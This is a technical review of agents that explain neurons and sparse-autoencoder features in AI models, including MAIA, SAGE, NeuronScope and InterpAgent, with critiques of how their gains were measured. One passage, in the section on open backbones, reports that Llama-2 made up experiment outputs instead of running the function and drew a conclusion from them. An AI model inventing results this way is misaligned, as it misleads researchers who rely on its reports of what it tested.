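On entity functions, every model did much worse as an unaided agent than when given ten examples and no experiments. The agents tended to start by testing simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving them two relevant words to start with fixed this, but experiments then added nothing to GPT-4's score. Experiments helped more on relations, where they raised GPT-4's score from 0.74 to 0.92. Schwettmann and colleagues write that their agents outperform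 non-interactive methods, but on entity functions this is true only when the agents are also given examples, and even then it isn't true of GPT-4.

An agent that has to guess which text activates a rare feature may use its whole budget finding the first example. This is a reason to run experiments after the one-shot pipeline's corpus scan rather than instead of it.

Numeric and string functions were harder. For these, the agent also had to write code that reproduces the function, and GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its verbal descriptions of string functions scored 0.82, because a description can pass the multiple-choice test even if it is too vague to turn into correct code. Functions that combine operations were usually harder than single ones. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

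Too few tests can't explain every failure. One numeric function stays at 9.7, drops steeply around $x = 6$ and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs showed the drop clearly: 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It nevertheless wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0. The benchmark accepts code $g$ for a function $f$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

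for $x$ between −128 and 128. Over the whole numbers in that range, GPT-4's code has an error of about 0.04, so it would pass with the drop in the wrong place. The function is flat almost everywhere, and the score mostly measures the flat parts.

### MAIA: an agent that makes its own images

In 2024, several of the same researchers at MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, presented MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. MAIA explains neurons in image models. Its backbone is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can also read images, and it runs experiments by writing short Python programs that call on a set of tools:

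- One tool finds the 15 images in a large photo collection, ImageNet, that activate the neuron most, and highlights the regions responsible.
- A second generates new images from a written prompt, using Stable Diffusion.
- A third edits an image according to an instruction, such as replacing a dog with a lion.
- A fourth asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the current hypotheses, to describe the highlighted regions or to summarise what a set of images has in common.
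- A log carries results over to later rounds. MAIA loses anything it does not log.

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a neuron show bow ties. The neuron might respond to bow ties, to formal clothes in general, or to whatever usually wears the tie. MAIA investigated one such case by generating a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. If both images activate the neuron, the wearer probably doesn't matter. MAIA then replaces the tie with a plain shirt and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. If the activation collapses, the tie was the cause; otherwise, MAIA has to look for something else in the picture. After each round, MAIA updates a list of hypotheses and writes the next program. When it is confident, it gives a longer description and a short label.

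A fixed set of photos often can't distinguish between these hypotheses, because the things they involve appear in the same photos. To test another neuron, MAIA used images of horses with antelope horns, which do not appear in ImageNet.

### MAIA against one-shot labels and human experts

The MAIA team tested the agent on 100 neurons from each of three image models: ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. They compared it with MILAN, a one-shot labelling method from 2022, and with eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. The researchers typically ran 7 rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

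For each neuron, GPT-4 turned every method's description into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose, from the pooled prompts, the seven that best fit each description and the seven that fit it worst. The team generated the images and measured the neuron's activations. This test is similar to generative accuracy and just as lenient towards descriptions that are too narrow.

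MAIA's matching images activated the neurons more than MILAN's in all three models. The averages rose from 2.99 to 3.50 in ResNet-152, from 1.03 to 1.93 in DINO and from 2.79 to 3.41 in CLIP. The gain was very uneven across layers, as the average activations on matching images show:

| Layer | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, stage 3 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.59 |
| ResNet-152, stage 4 | 5.41 | 7.10 | 7.89 |
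| DINO, layer 9 | 3.50 | 6.31 | 8.64 |
| DINO, layer 11 | −1.56 | −1.41 | −0.61 |
| CLIP, stage 3 | 2.24 | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| CLIP, stage 4 | 3.56 | 4.90 | 4.92 |

Most of the improvement comes from a few late layers, where neurons tend to respond to whole objects. In stage 3 of ResNet-152, MAIA's experiments did not improve on MILAN, while human experts using the same tools doubled the activation. This comparison covers only about six neurons, so the size of the gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that MAIA missed better experiments it could have run.

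MAIA also differs from MILAN in two ways at once, since it runs experiments and uses a much more capable model to interpret the results. GPT-4V might have beaten MILAN without experiments, using only the 15 photos that activate each neuron most strongly.

### Taking tools away

The team's tests with fewer tools come closer to separating the two. These tests used the quarter of the neurons that human experts had labelled. With only the photos that activated each neuron most strongly, average activations on matching images were 3.53 for ResNet-152, 1.48 for DINO and 2.34 for CLIP. With only generated images, they were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. The full set of tools did better on average than either, which fits the FIND result that an agent does best when it starts from real examples and then experiments.

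Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, gave 4.64, 1.88 and 4.34. The increase for ResNet-152 was larger than MAIA's average lead over MILAN on that model. The team takes this as a sign that the tools limited MAIA more than its skill in using them did, although the result for DINO did not improve. The versions' computation budgets were not matched. The version with only photos had fewer experiments to run, so it may also have used less computation.

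### Synthetic neurons and a practical test

The team also built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions were known, using an object detector that takes a written concept as input. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The obvious way to test the dog neuron is with an image of a dog without a leash, but the images that activate the neuron most strongly won't include one.

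Human judges chose which of two descriptions better matched the true answer. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, though the experts had labelled only a quarter of the neurons. This is better evidence than the activation scores, because a description that is too narrow should lose to one that matches the answer. But the concepts are simple because the object detector has to recognise them. The detector can't imitate neurons that respond to edges or to radial patterns such as wheel spokes and petals.

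A third experiment tested whether the explanations are useful. The team trained a small network to recognise four dog breeds from images in which each breed nearly always appeared against the same kind of background. On test images with different pairings, the network's accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA then examined 50 of its neurons and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier using only those 22 reached 83.7%. Using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method from the same biased data gave 75.7%, and using 22 chosen at random gave an average of 70.5%. With balanced data, which MAIA did not have, the statistical method reached 86.5%.

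No language model scores this test, so MAIA could not do well on it with a description that merely sounds right. But the team did not have a one-shot explainer choose neurons, so we can't tell from the 83.7% how much the experiments contributed.

### How MAIA fails

The MAIA team found two main kinds of failure.

First, the image tools do not always follow instructions. Stable Diffusion often attaches an attribute to the wrong object, and the editing tool struggles with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. MAIA then interprets the activation as if the image matched the request, and can reach the wrong explanation. The editing tool also handles "remove" badly, which is why MAIA's instructions tell it to replace the bow tie with something else.

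The second is confirmation bias. If MAIA generates an image that activates the neuron more than any photo did, it sometimes stops testing and describes only that image. For example, after one underwater scene got a high activation, MAIA wrote an overly specific description without testing anything else. The fresh copy of GPT-4V is meant to limit this bias, but MAIA's instructions probably encourage it. The instructions are to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments, which discounts the low activations that would show a hypothesis to be too broad. The experiment log can also include a reminder to continue, but only while activations stay below a threshold, so a single image with a high enough activation ends the reminders.

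Both failures limit how much extra computation can improve MAIA's explanations. Allowing more rounds won't help an agent that stops after its first success, and more rounds may add errors if the images are wrong. The team concluded that MAIA still needs human supervision, partly because it also draws conclusions from small samples.

Atkinson and Feucht criticise both MAIA and OpenAI's revision step for testing only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's answers.

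### When the backbone is an open model

MAIA depended on GPT-4V, which had usage limits and fees. The team built MAIA so that others could swap in open models as these improved. Using an open model also makes results easier to reproduce, because a company can withdraw a closed model at any time.

In 2023, open models could not do this kind of investigation well. Llama-2 averaged 1.4 rounds per function on FIND, and it often made up results instead of running the function. For a function about journalism, it invented outputs of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.6 for "car", then concluded that the function responds to physical objects. Extra computation is harmful in such a run, because the invented experiments make a guess look like a finding. Llama-2 did much better on entity functions when it received real examples, so part of the problem was running experiments, not interpreting them.

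Open models have improved a lot since then, and *AnyBottle* (2026) runs MAIA with open vision-language models on the researchers' own hardware. These models have a context window of 32,000 tokens, which has to hold both the instructions and the history of the investigation, so the instructions are much shorter. The agent is asked to use only one to three prompts or edits per program, and it must not recreate or overwrite the objects that connect it to the neuron. The original MAIA was allowed to continue until it had proved or disproved all its hypotheses, but this version is told to conclude after 25 rounds. Human experts typically took 7 rounds, and 39 on the hardest neurons.

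Smaller experiments save space, but each conclusion rests on less evidence, and small samples were already one of MAIA's weaknesses. The shorter list of tools also leaves out the agent's main protection against confirmation bias, a second model that describes images without knowing the hypotheses.

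## SAGE and Multi-Shot AutoInterp: agents that report better feature explanations

MAIA sometimes went wrong because its image generator did not draw what MAIA had specified. An agent that explains a language model avoids this problem because it writes its test sentences itself. Han and colleagues released SAGE, an agent that explains SAE features this way, in November 2025 and presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. SAGE's scores are the strongest published evidence that experiments improve feature explanations.

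### How SAGE works

GPT-5 plays every role in SAGE: explainer, designer, analyzer and reviewer. For each feature, the procedure is as follows.

1. SAGE takes from Neuronpedia the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly.
2. The explainer writes four hypotheses. Its instructions demand specific claims ("English -tion suffixes", not "English words") and at least one claim about what should not activate the feature.
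3. The designer writes a test text for each hypothesis.
4. SAGE runs each text through the model and the SAE and records the activation.
5. The analyzer accepts, rejects, refines or "refutes" each hypothesis. Refining means rewriting a hypothesis that is partly right. Refuting, despite its name, means keeping the hypothesis and writing a different test to find out why the expected activation did not occur.
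6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reaches a limit on turns.
7. The reviewer looks for gaps and contradictions, and can ask for two or three more short tests per hypothesis. After at most three reviews, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation, which can list several meanings.

Han and colleagues implement step 5 with a prompt instead of a fixed rule. GPT-5 receives all the earlier tests and decides whether an activation is strong enough to accept a hypothesis.

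A strong activation is weak evidence for a hypothesis if other hypotheses also predict it. For example, a feature that activates on "I can't find it" might respond to negative contractions in general or only to the word "can't". Separating these hypotheses requires a text for which they make different predictions, such as "I don't know", which should activate the feature only if it responds to negative contractions in general. SAGE depends on its negative claims, rival hypotheses and reviewer to produce such texts.

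### From "n't" to "can't"

SAGE tested a feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small open model. Neuronpedia's one-shot method labelled the feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and the feature did not activate on either. SAGE's final explanation is that the feature detects the ending of "can't". The one-shot label was a reasonable guess, because examples that all contain "can't" would fit both explanations.

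A second example is less convincing. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Gemma-2-2b was about multithreading synchronisation, "especially lock-related constructs and events". SAGE confirmed that the feature activates on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, and found no activation on "He turned the lock on the door." Han and colleagues present the feature as polysemantic and the label as vague. But the label already limited the feature to programming, so the result for the door sentence is consistent with it, and SAGE's explanation also describes a single concept.

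Other explanations are very specific. SAGE found that one feature in an early layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, responds to the word "terrestrial" and its fragment "restrial", whereas the one-shot label described land habitats and ecosystems. SAGE gave another feature two explanations. The first is that it responds to the word "amnesty", except in "Amnesty International", and the second is that it responds to a handful of words such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

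### Results in twelve settings

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on ten random features per layer, in four layers of each of three models. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods, which matters because He and colleagues found that it writes much better one-shot labels than the older model Neuronpedia uses by default.

| Model and layer | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
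|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b, 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b, 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4b, 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4b, 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
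| Gemma-2-2b, 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy rises with SAGE in all twelve settings and almost doubles on average. If neither method were better, SAGE would win all twelve about once in 4,096 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. The result for any single setting is far less certain, because it averages only ten features.

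That uncertainty affects the paper's conclusion that SAGE helps most in deeper layers, for which Han and colleagues cite a 458% improvement on layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b. The percentage is large mainly because the one-shot score there is only 0.12. Averaged over the three models, generative accuracy rises by 0.29 in layer 3, 0.33 in layer 7, 0.18 in layer 11 and 0.34 in layer 23, which shows no clear trend with depth. SAGE also leaves a lot unexplained. In layer 11 of Qwen, 77% of the sentences written from its explanations fail to activate the feature strongly.

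Predictive accuracy rises by only 0.07 on average, and one comparison is a tie. The gain is 0.12 on GPT-OSS, 0.07 on Gemma and 0.02 on Qwen, even though generative accuracy more than doubles on Qwen.

### Why generative accuracy rises four times as much

SAGE's loop and the generative score use nearly the same test. In the loop, GPT-5 reads a hypothesis, writes a text that should activate the feature and checks whether it does. For the score, a language model does the same with the final explanation. SAGE keeps a hypothesis only if texts written from it activate the feature, and one-shot labels aren't selected this way. This could raise SAGE's score even though the score uses new sentences. SAEExplainer's training reward overlapped with its main test in the same way, and its improvement looked smaller on more independent tests.

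SAGE's explanations also include words that have already activated the feature, such as "Recreational" and "Recreativo" for one Qwen feature. A model that has to write activating sentences can copy these words. A one-shot label that listed the strongest tokens from the ten examples would give much of the same advantage with almost no extra computation. Han and colleagues did not test such a label, which would be a useful control.

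Narrowing an explanation raises predictive accuracy much less. Han and colleagues computed it on new texts from the feature's high, medium and low activation ranges. A scorer that expects activation on every "n't" will be right about the "can't" in such a text, and will be wrong only if the text also contains a "don't". So even a perfect correction of a broad label may barely change the score. The small rise in predictive accuracy is therefore compatible with a real improvement, and we can't treat the 0.07 as the true gain with the overlap removed.

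*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides independent evidence that broad labels are a problem. Tian and colleagues showed a language model texts that activate a feature and had it write similar ones, without giving it an explanation of the feature. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general. Without descriptions, most of the 2,061 features they examined in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b activated reliably on the new texts. The one-shot score of 0.36 for layer 11 of the same model therefore probably reflects poor labels more than unreliable features. The comparison is loose, though, because they left out many features, including the rarest, and counted any activation, however weak.

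They also found features that would mislead an agent. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where the texts came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. An agent testing such a feature could have the right hypothesis, write a good test text, see no activation and reject the hypothesis. With more tests, it would find a pattern of gaps that has no simple description.

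### What the extra tokens bought

Han and colleagues varied the number of starting hypotheses to see how much SAGE gains from more of them.

| Starting hypotheses | Predictive accuracy | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.648 | 26,500 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 26,500 |
| 15 | 0.667 | 31,500 |

Going from 5 to 10 adds 0.016 to the score, and going from 10 to 15 adds 0.003 and uses 19% more tokens. Han and colleagues attribute the flattening to redundant hypotheses. They call the scores at 10 and 15 statistically equivalent but report no test, and the 0.016 gain could also be noise.

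The paper's account of this experiment is inconsistent. It gives the same token count for 5 and 10 hypotheses while saying that 5 uses the fewest tokens. It adopts 10 as the default, but the main experiments and the published prompt both list 4. Perhaps the setting changed during the project, or the 10 was confused with the number of example texts, which is also ten. One example explanation is also attributed to feature 148,551 of an SAE with about 16,000 features, which is impossible. These errors make it hard to know which version of SAGE produced the main results, though they don't overturn those results.

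Removing the tests would have been more informative than varying the number of hypotheses, which can't show whether the gain comes from the tests. SAGE could write its four hypotheses, skip steps 3 to 6 and combine the hypotheses. If that version scored nearly as well, the gain would come from drafting several hypotheses and writing a longer, more exact explanation.

Han and colleagues also didn't give the one-shot method an equal budget, since they compared SAGE with only one one-shot description. Liu and colleagues, who later ran SAGE on other features, counted 796,000 tokens per feature, which would be about 30 turns at 26,500 tokens each. Choi and colleagues' explainer needed 2,200 input tokens per description, so the same budget would cover the input for about 360 one-shot descriptions, not counting the tokens needed to score them.

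### SAGE on a stricter score

Liu and colleagues ran SAGE as a baseline for their own agent, DAFI, on 100 Gemma-2-2B features from five layers. Their input score includes near misses, which generative accuracy leaves out. A language model reads the explanation and writes some texts that should activate the feature and some closely related texts that should not. If Act is the share of the first group that activates the feature and Bnd is the share of the second group that does not, the score is

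$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act}+\text{Bnd}}.$$

This formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. In the earlier worked example, the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow for the "stop" feature. Yet every text that fits the explanation activates the feature, so its generative accuracy and Act are both 1. Now suppose the feature also activates on one of four near misses, "the rain won't stop". Bnd is then 0.75, and the score falls to 0.86.

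SAGE scored 78.3% and DAFI 91.4%, using similar numbers of tokens. DAFI had an advantage because it uses this same score to revise its explanations, much as SAGE's loop favors generative accuracy. Liu and colleagues' result for DAFI's first drafts is harder to dismiss, because DAFI wrote these from Neuronpedia's examples before any revision. The drafts averaged 82.1%, apparently on the same 100 features, and so outscored complete SAGE runs.

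DAFI's drafting prompt may have asked for clear boundaries, and a team with its own agent to promote has little reason to get the best out of SAGE. Either could explain the result. Still, the result makes it less likely that SAGE's loop accounts for all of its lead over Neuronpedia's labels, because a better first prompt might have closed much of the gap.

DAFI's revisions raised its own score by 9.3 points when it started with real example texts. The gain was 15.8 points when it started without them and had to find activating words by putting single tokens into a short template. Its final score was still slightly higher with examples (91.4%) than without (88.5%). FIND's agents also did best when they started from examples.

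Token count was a poor guide to quality across agents. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, for 25 features. On a restricted budget, it used 3.1 million tokens per feature and got an input score of 84.0%. Without the restriction, it used 13.3 million and got 94.0%. More computation improved Claude Code's score, but DAFI came within 3 points of the higher score with about one eighteenth of the tokens. DAFI also saves lessons from successful revisions and reuses them. With these lessons, the share of new features that passed all its input and output tests rose from 58% to 92%. Computation used on one feature can therefore help with later ones, a benefit that tokens per feature does not measure.

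### Multi-Shot AutoInterp and features that look uninterpretable

SAGE was tested on a random sample of features, many of which were probably easy to explain. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, focuses on difficult SAE features. Its agents also form hypotheses, test them on new texts and revise them based on the activations. On these difficult features, their explanations had 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than those from existing automated methods.

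The abstract gives this figure without a sample size, a token budget or a compute-matched baseline. It is also unclear whether 7.7% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the existing methods scored 0.60, a 7.7% relative gain would be 4.6 percentage points.

The choice of features could also create an apparent gain. Suppose researchers call a feature difficult because its one-shot explanation scored badly. Some of those low scores will be due to bad luck with the test texts. If half of the variation in scores is noise, features that scored 10 points below average will score only about 5 points below average on fresh texts, with the same explanations. An agent tested on the fresh texts would seem to gain about 5 points even if its explanations were no better. Researchers can avoid this by rescoring the one-shot explanations on the same fresh texts.

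Researchers usually call a feature uninterpretable after people or models have failed to explain it from a fixed set of examples. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that they may have failed because they made only one attempt. Its main example is a feature that seemed uninterpretable to the paper's own researchers until their agents found that it activates on tokens representing conceptual parallelism.

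A one-shot explainer would have trouble explaining such a feature because parallel ideas need not share words or a topic, so a list of activating tokens looks random. An experiment can test whether the feature responds to the words or to the relation between them. The agent could take "the heart is a pump and the kidney is a filter", swap in two other organs and their functions, and check whether the feature still activates. It could then keep the original words but break the parallel. If the feature activates in the first test but not the second, it responds to the relation rather than the vocabulary.

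One such feature shows that some opaque features have an explanation people can understand, but not how many do. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* goes beyond this evidence when it raises its estimate of how many features people could ultimately understand and expresses hope that these will include features relevant to safety. Explaining such a feature also doesn't show that experiments were necessary. For one of Choi and colleagues' neurons, four of five one-shot descriptions failed and the fifth was right, so a one-shot explainer that fails on its first attempt at a feature may succeed on its twentieth. To show that a feature needs interaction, researchers would have to give a one-shot explainer as many attempts as the agent's budget allows and find that they all fail.

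Some opaque features need a different kind of evidence. The late feature in EleutherAI's gender-bias circuit made sense only once the explainer was shown which next words the feature promoted, and thousands of new input texts would not have helped.

### NeuronScope: one explanation for each meaning

A polysemantic neuron needs more than one explanation, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first separates the neuron's meanings and then spends its extra computation on each one. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites the explanation of each meaning for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and the method keeps the candidate with the best simulation score.

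NeuronScope tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of twelve layers, four from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen3-4b. It found between two and three meanings per neuron in Gemma and Qwen and about five in Llama. The rewriting raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.55, with gains of 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer.

This is weaker support for iteration than it looks, because the rewriting step runs no experiments on new texts chosen to test a hypothesis. The published prompt gives GPT-4o only the earlier explanations and their scores, not the texts an explanation got wrong, so it can't work out why a score was low. The procedure is closer to best-of-40 selection with hints than to SAGE. The obvious control is 40 independent attempts at each meaning, but Liu, Miao and colleagues compared the procedure with the unrewritten explanation instead.

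Selection may account for part of the gain. The paper describes the scoring texts as held out because the explainer did not see them, but the rewriting step uses scores on those texts to choose the winner, and the paper mentions no separate set for the final score. If each rating contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 40 equally good explanations would appear about 0.065 better than the average. The real inflation is probably smaller because all the candidates are scored on the same texts. The paper also reports that scores level off after about five rounds, but this is based on 20 Llama neurons that were followed for only five rounds.

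One of NeuronScope's worked examples shows what the score can miss. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the first draft was about words such as "calculate" and "compute". None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, so the clustering step probably discarded it. One describes code with misplaced or empty double curly brackets. NeuronScope's excerpts use double curly brackets to mark the activating tokens, and the explainer seems to have mistaken these marks for part of the text. The mistake remained after five rounds of rewriting, although the wording became more polished.

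NeuronScope can also split a neuron into too many meanings. For another neuron, Choi and colleagues' method listed American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often mentioned near a university. NeuronScope gave three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two, so counting them separately overstates how polysemantic the neuron is.

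## InterpAgent: what repeated refinement buys and what it costs

Han and colleagues judged SAGE by how much its average scores rose. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) instead counts how often a revised explanation from its agent, InterpAgent, ranks above the one-shot explanation it started from. This happened for about 80% of features with the paper's two stronger language models. But each one-shot explanation is compared with four revisions, so revisions should win often even if they are no better.

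### How InterpAgent works

InterpAgent consists of a supervisor and two agents. FeatureFinder looks for features related to a topic by comparing activations on different groups of prompts, such as French and German ones. FeatureExplainer then explains a chosen feature. Most tests used SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 models.

FeatureExplainer works as follows.

1. A language model writes a one-shot explanation from the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
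2. The model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and 12 matched controls that should not.
3. The agent runs the prompts through Gemma and the SAE and records the activations.
4. It scores the explanation on seven metrics.
5. It looks at the metrics with the worst results and revises the explanation to fix them. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that the explanation is too broad. Each revision must differ from earlier attempts in meaning and structure.
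6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, for up to four rounds in the main experiment. It stops early if the same explanation stays on top, its rank barely improves and new controls reveal no further errors.

If two explanations with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

The matched controls are a strength, because they can supply the near misses that random texts rarely contain.

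### The seven metrics

| Metric | How InterpAgent computes it |
|---|---|
| Detection | A language model uses the explanation to sort five activating and five non-activating texts. |
| Fuzzing | The agent marks one or two random tokens in each activating text. The score is the share of texts for which the language model says these tokens caused the activation. |
| Surprisal | The language model rates how well each text fits the explanation. The score compares the averages for activating and non-activating texts. |
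| Embedding similarity | A small model measures whether the explanation is closer in meaning to the activating texts than to the others. |
| p-value | A t-test checks whether activations are higher on the activating texts than on the controls. |
| Cohen's d | The difference between the two average activations, divided by their standard deviation. |
| Judge | The language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the explanation fits the strongest examples. |

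InterpAgent ranks all the explanations of a feature on each metric and averages the ranks. If $r_m(h)$ is the rank of explanation $h$ on metric $m$, its overall score is

$$\bar{r}(h) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} r_m(h),$$

and the lowest average wins.

Two of the metrics are looser than Paulo and colleagues' originals. Their fuzzing test mixes right and wrong marks, but InterpAgent's version marks random tokens and counts every "yes" as a success, although the right answer will often be "no". Their surprisal metric measures whether the explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts, whereas InterpAgent's version is just a rating.

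The p-value and Cohen's d also measure nearly the same thing. When the groups are the same size, both depend on the gap in activations relative to the spread. An explanation that separates the two groups well therefore gets credit twice.

### From troubleshooting to informal French

One feature in layer 0 had a one-shot label about "knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The label described the subject of the example texts but not their language, colloquial French. All four of InterpAgent's revisions mentioned informal French.

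| | One-shot | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Surprisal | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| p-value | 1.00 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.879 | 0.026 |
| Cohen's d | 0.00 | 2.24 | 2.53 | −0.72 | 1.39 |
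| Judge | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average rank | 4.07 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 3.50 | 3.21 |

The clearest evidence against the one-shot label is its Cohen's d of zero, which means the prompts written to match it activated the feature no more than the controls did. Its detection score of 0.89 barely reflected the error, since one missed text out of ten would give the same score. The label also ranked first on surprisal, despite being wrong.

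Revisions 2 and 3 are nearly equivalent explanations, both describing informal French phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet revision 2 has the best Cohen's d and revision 3 has a negative one, which means its prompts written to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. The agent writes new prompts for each explanation, and the choice of prompts seems to have mattered more here than the explanation.

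All four revisions may also share a mistake. Each combines French with technology, and none is simply "informal French". If the feature responds to informal French on any subject, colloquial French sentences about cooking would activate it too. Testing a few such sentences as controls would show whether technology belongs in the explanation.

Revision 2 ranks first only because of the questionable fuzzing metric. Without fuzzing, it ties with revision 1. The one-shot label comes last either way, so revising it does seem to help.

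### How often a revision ranked first

In the main experiment, the same language model wrote the one-shot explanation and the revisions. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. The Claude figure is based on only 60 features. The GPT-4o mini figure is a simple average of two layers, although one has fifteen times as many features as the other. Counting every feature equally lowers it to 61%.

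Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report how often each explanation ranked first, in per cent of features:

| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
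| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

The InterpAgent paper concludes that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. That fits the results for Gemini, but with Claude and GPT-4o mini, explanations from rounds 3 and 4 ranked first more often than those from rounds 1 and 2.

### What chance would give

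Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't compare these win rates with a chance level, so we do so here. Suppose revising has no effect on quality, so the first explanation and its four revisions are equally good, and independent luck with the test prompts decides which one ranks first. Each explanation would then win for 20% of features, and the four revisions together would win for 80%.

The results for the two stronger models are close to chance. Claude's one-shot explanation won for 10 of 60 features, where chance would give 12, and Gemini's won for 62 of 300, where chance would give 60. The individual revisions also won about equally often. A chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ from an equal split by more than luck would explain, gives p = 0.88 for Claude and p = 0.18 for Gemini, so neither result can be distinguished from what five equally good explanations would produce.

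GPT-4o mini's revisions did worse than this chance level. Its one-shot explanation won for 34% of features in one layer and 39% in the other, well over the fifth expected by chance. Its first revision won for only 6% and 9%, so the first round often seems to have made the explanation worse.

Gemini's revisions beat its first attempt for 79% of features, about as often as four more first attempts would have. If a language model wrote five one-shot explanations of a feature and ran no experiments to improve them, each would be equally likely to rank first, so on average one of the last four would rank first for 80% of features.

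However, revisions are not independent attempts. The four revisions of the French feature's label closely resemble one another, and similar explanations may do well or badly together. If the revisions were identical, they would always do equally well, and the comparison would be between two explanations instead of five. A revision would then win by chance only 50% of the time, and 79% would be a large and real gain.

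Most cases will fall in between. The next table assumes that all five explanations are equally good on average, that their scores are normally distributed, and that the revisions' scores are correlated with one another but not with the one-shot explanation's.

| Correlation between the revisions' scores | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revision ranks first | 80% | 71% | 63% | 50% |

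At a correlation of 0.5, Gemini's 79% would be 8 points above chance. At 0.8, it would be 16 points above, and even GPT-4o mini's result would be roughly at chance instead of below it.

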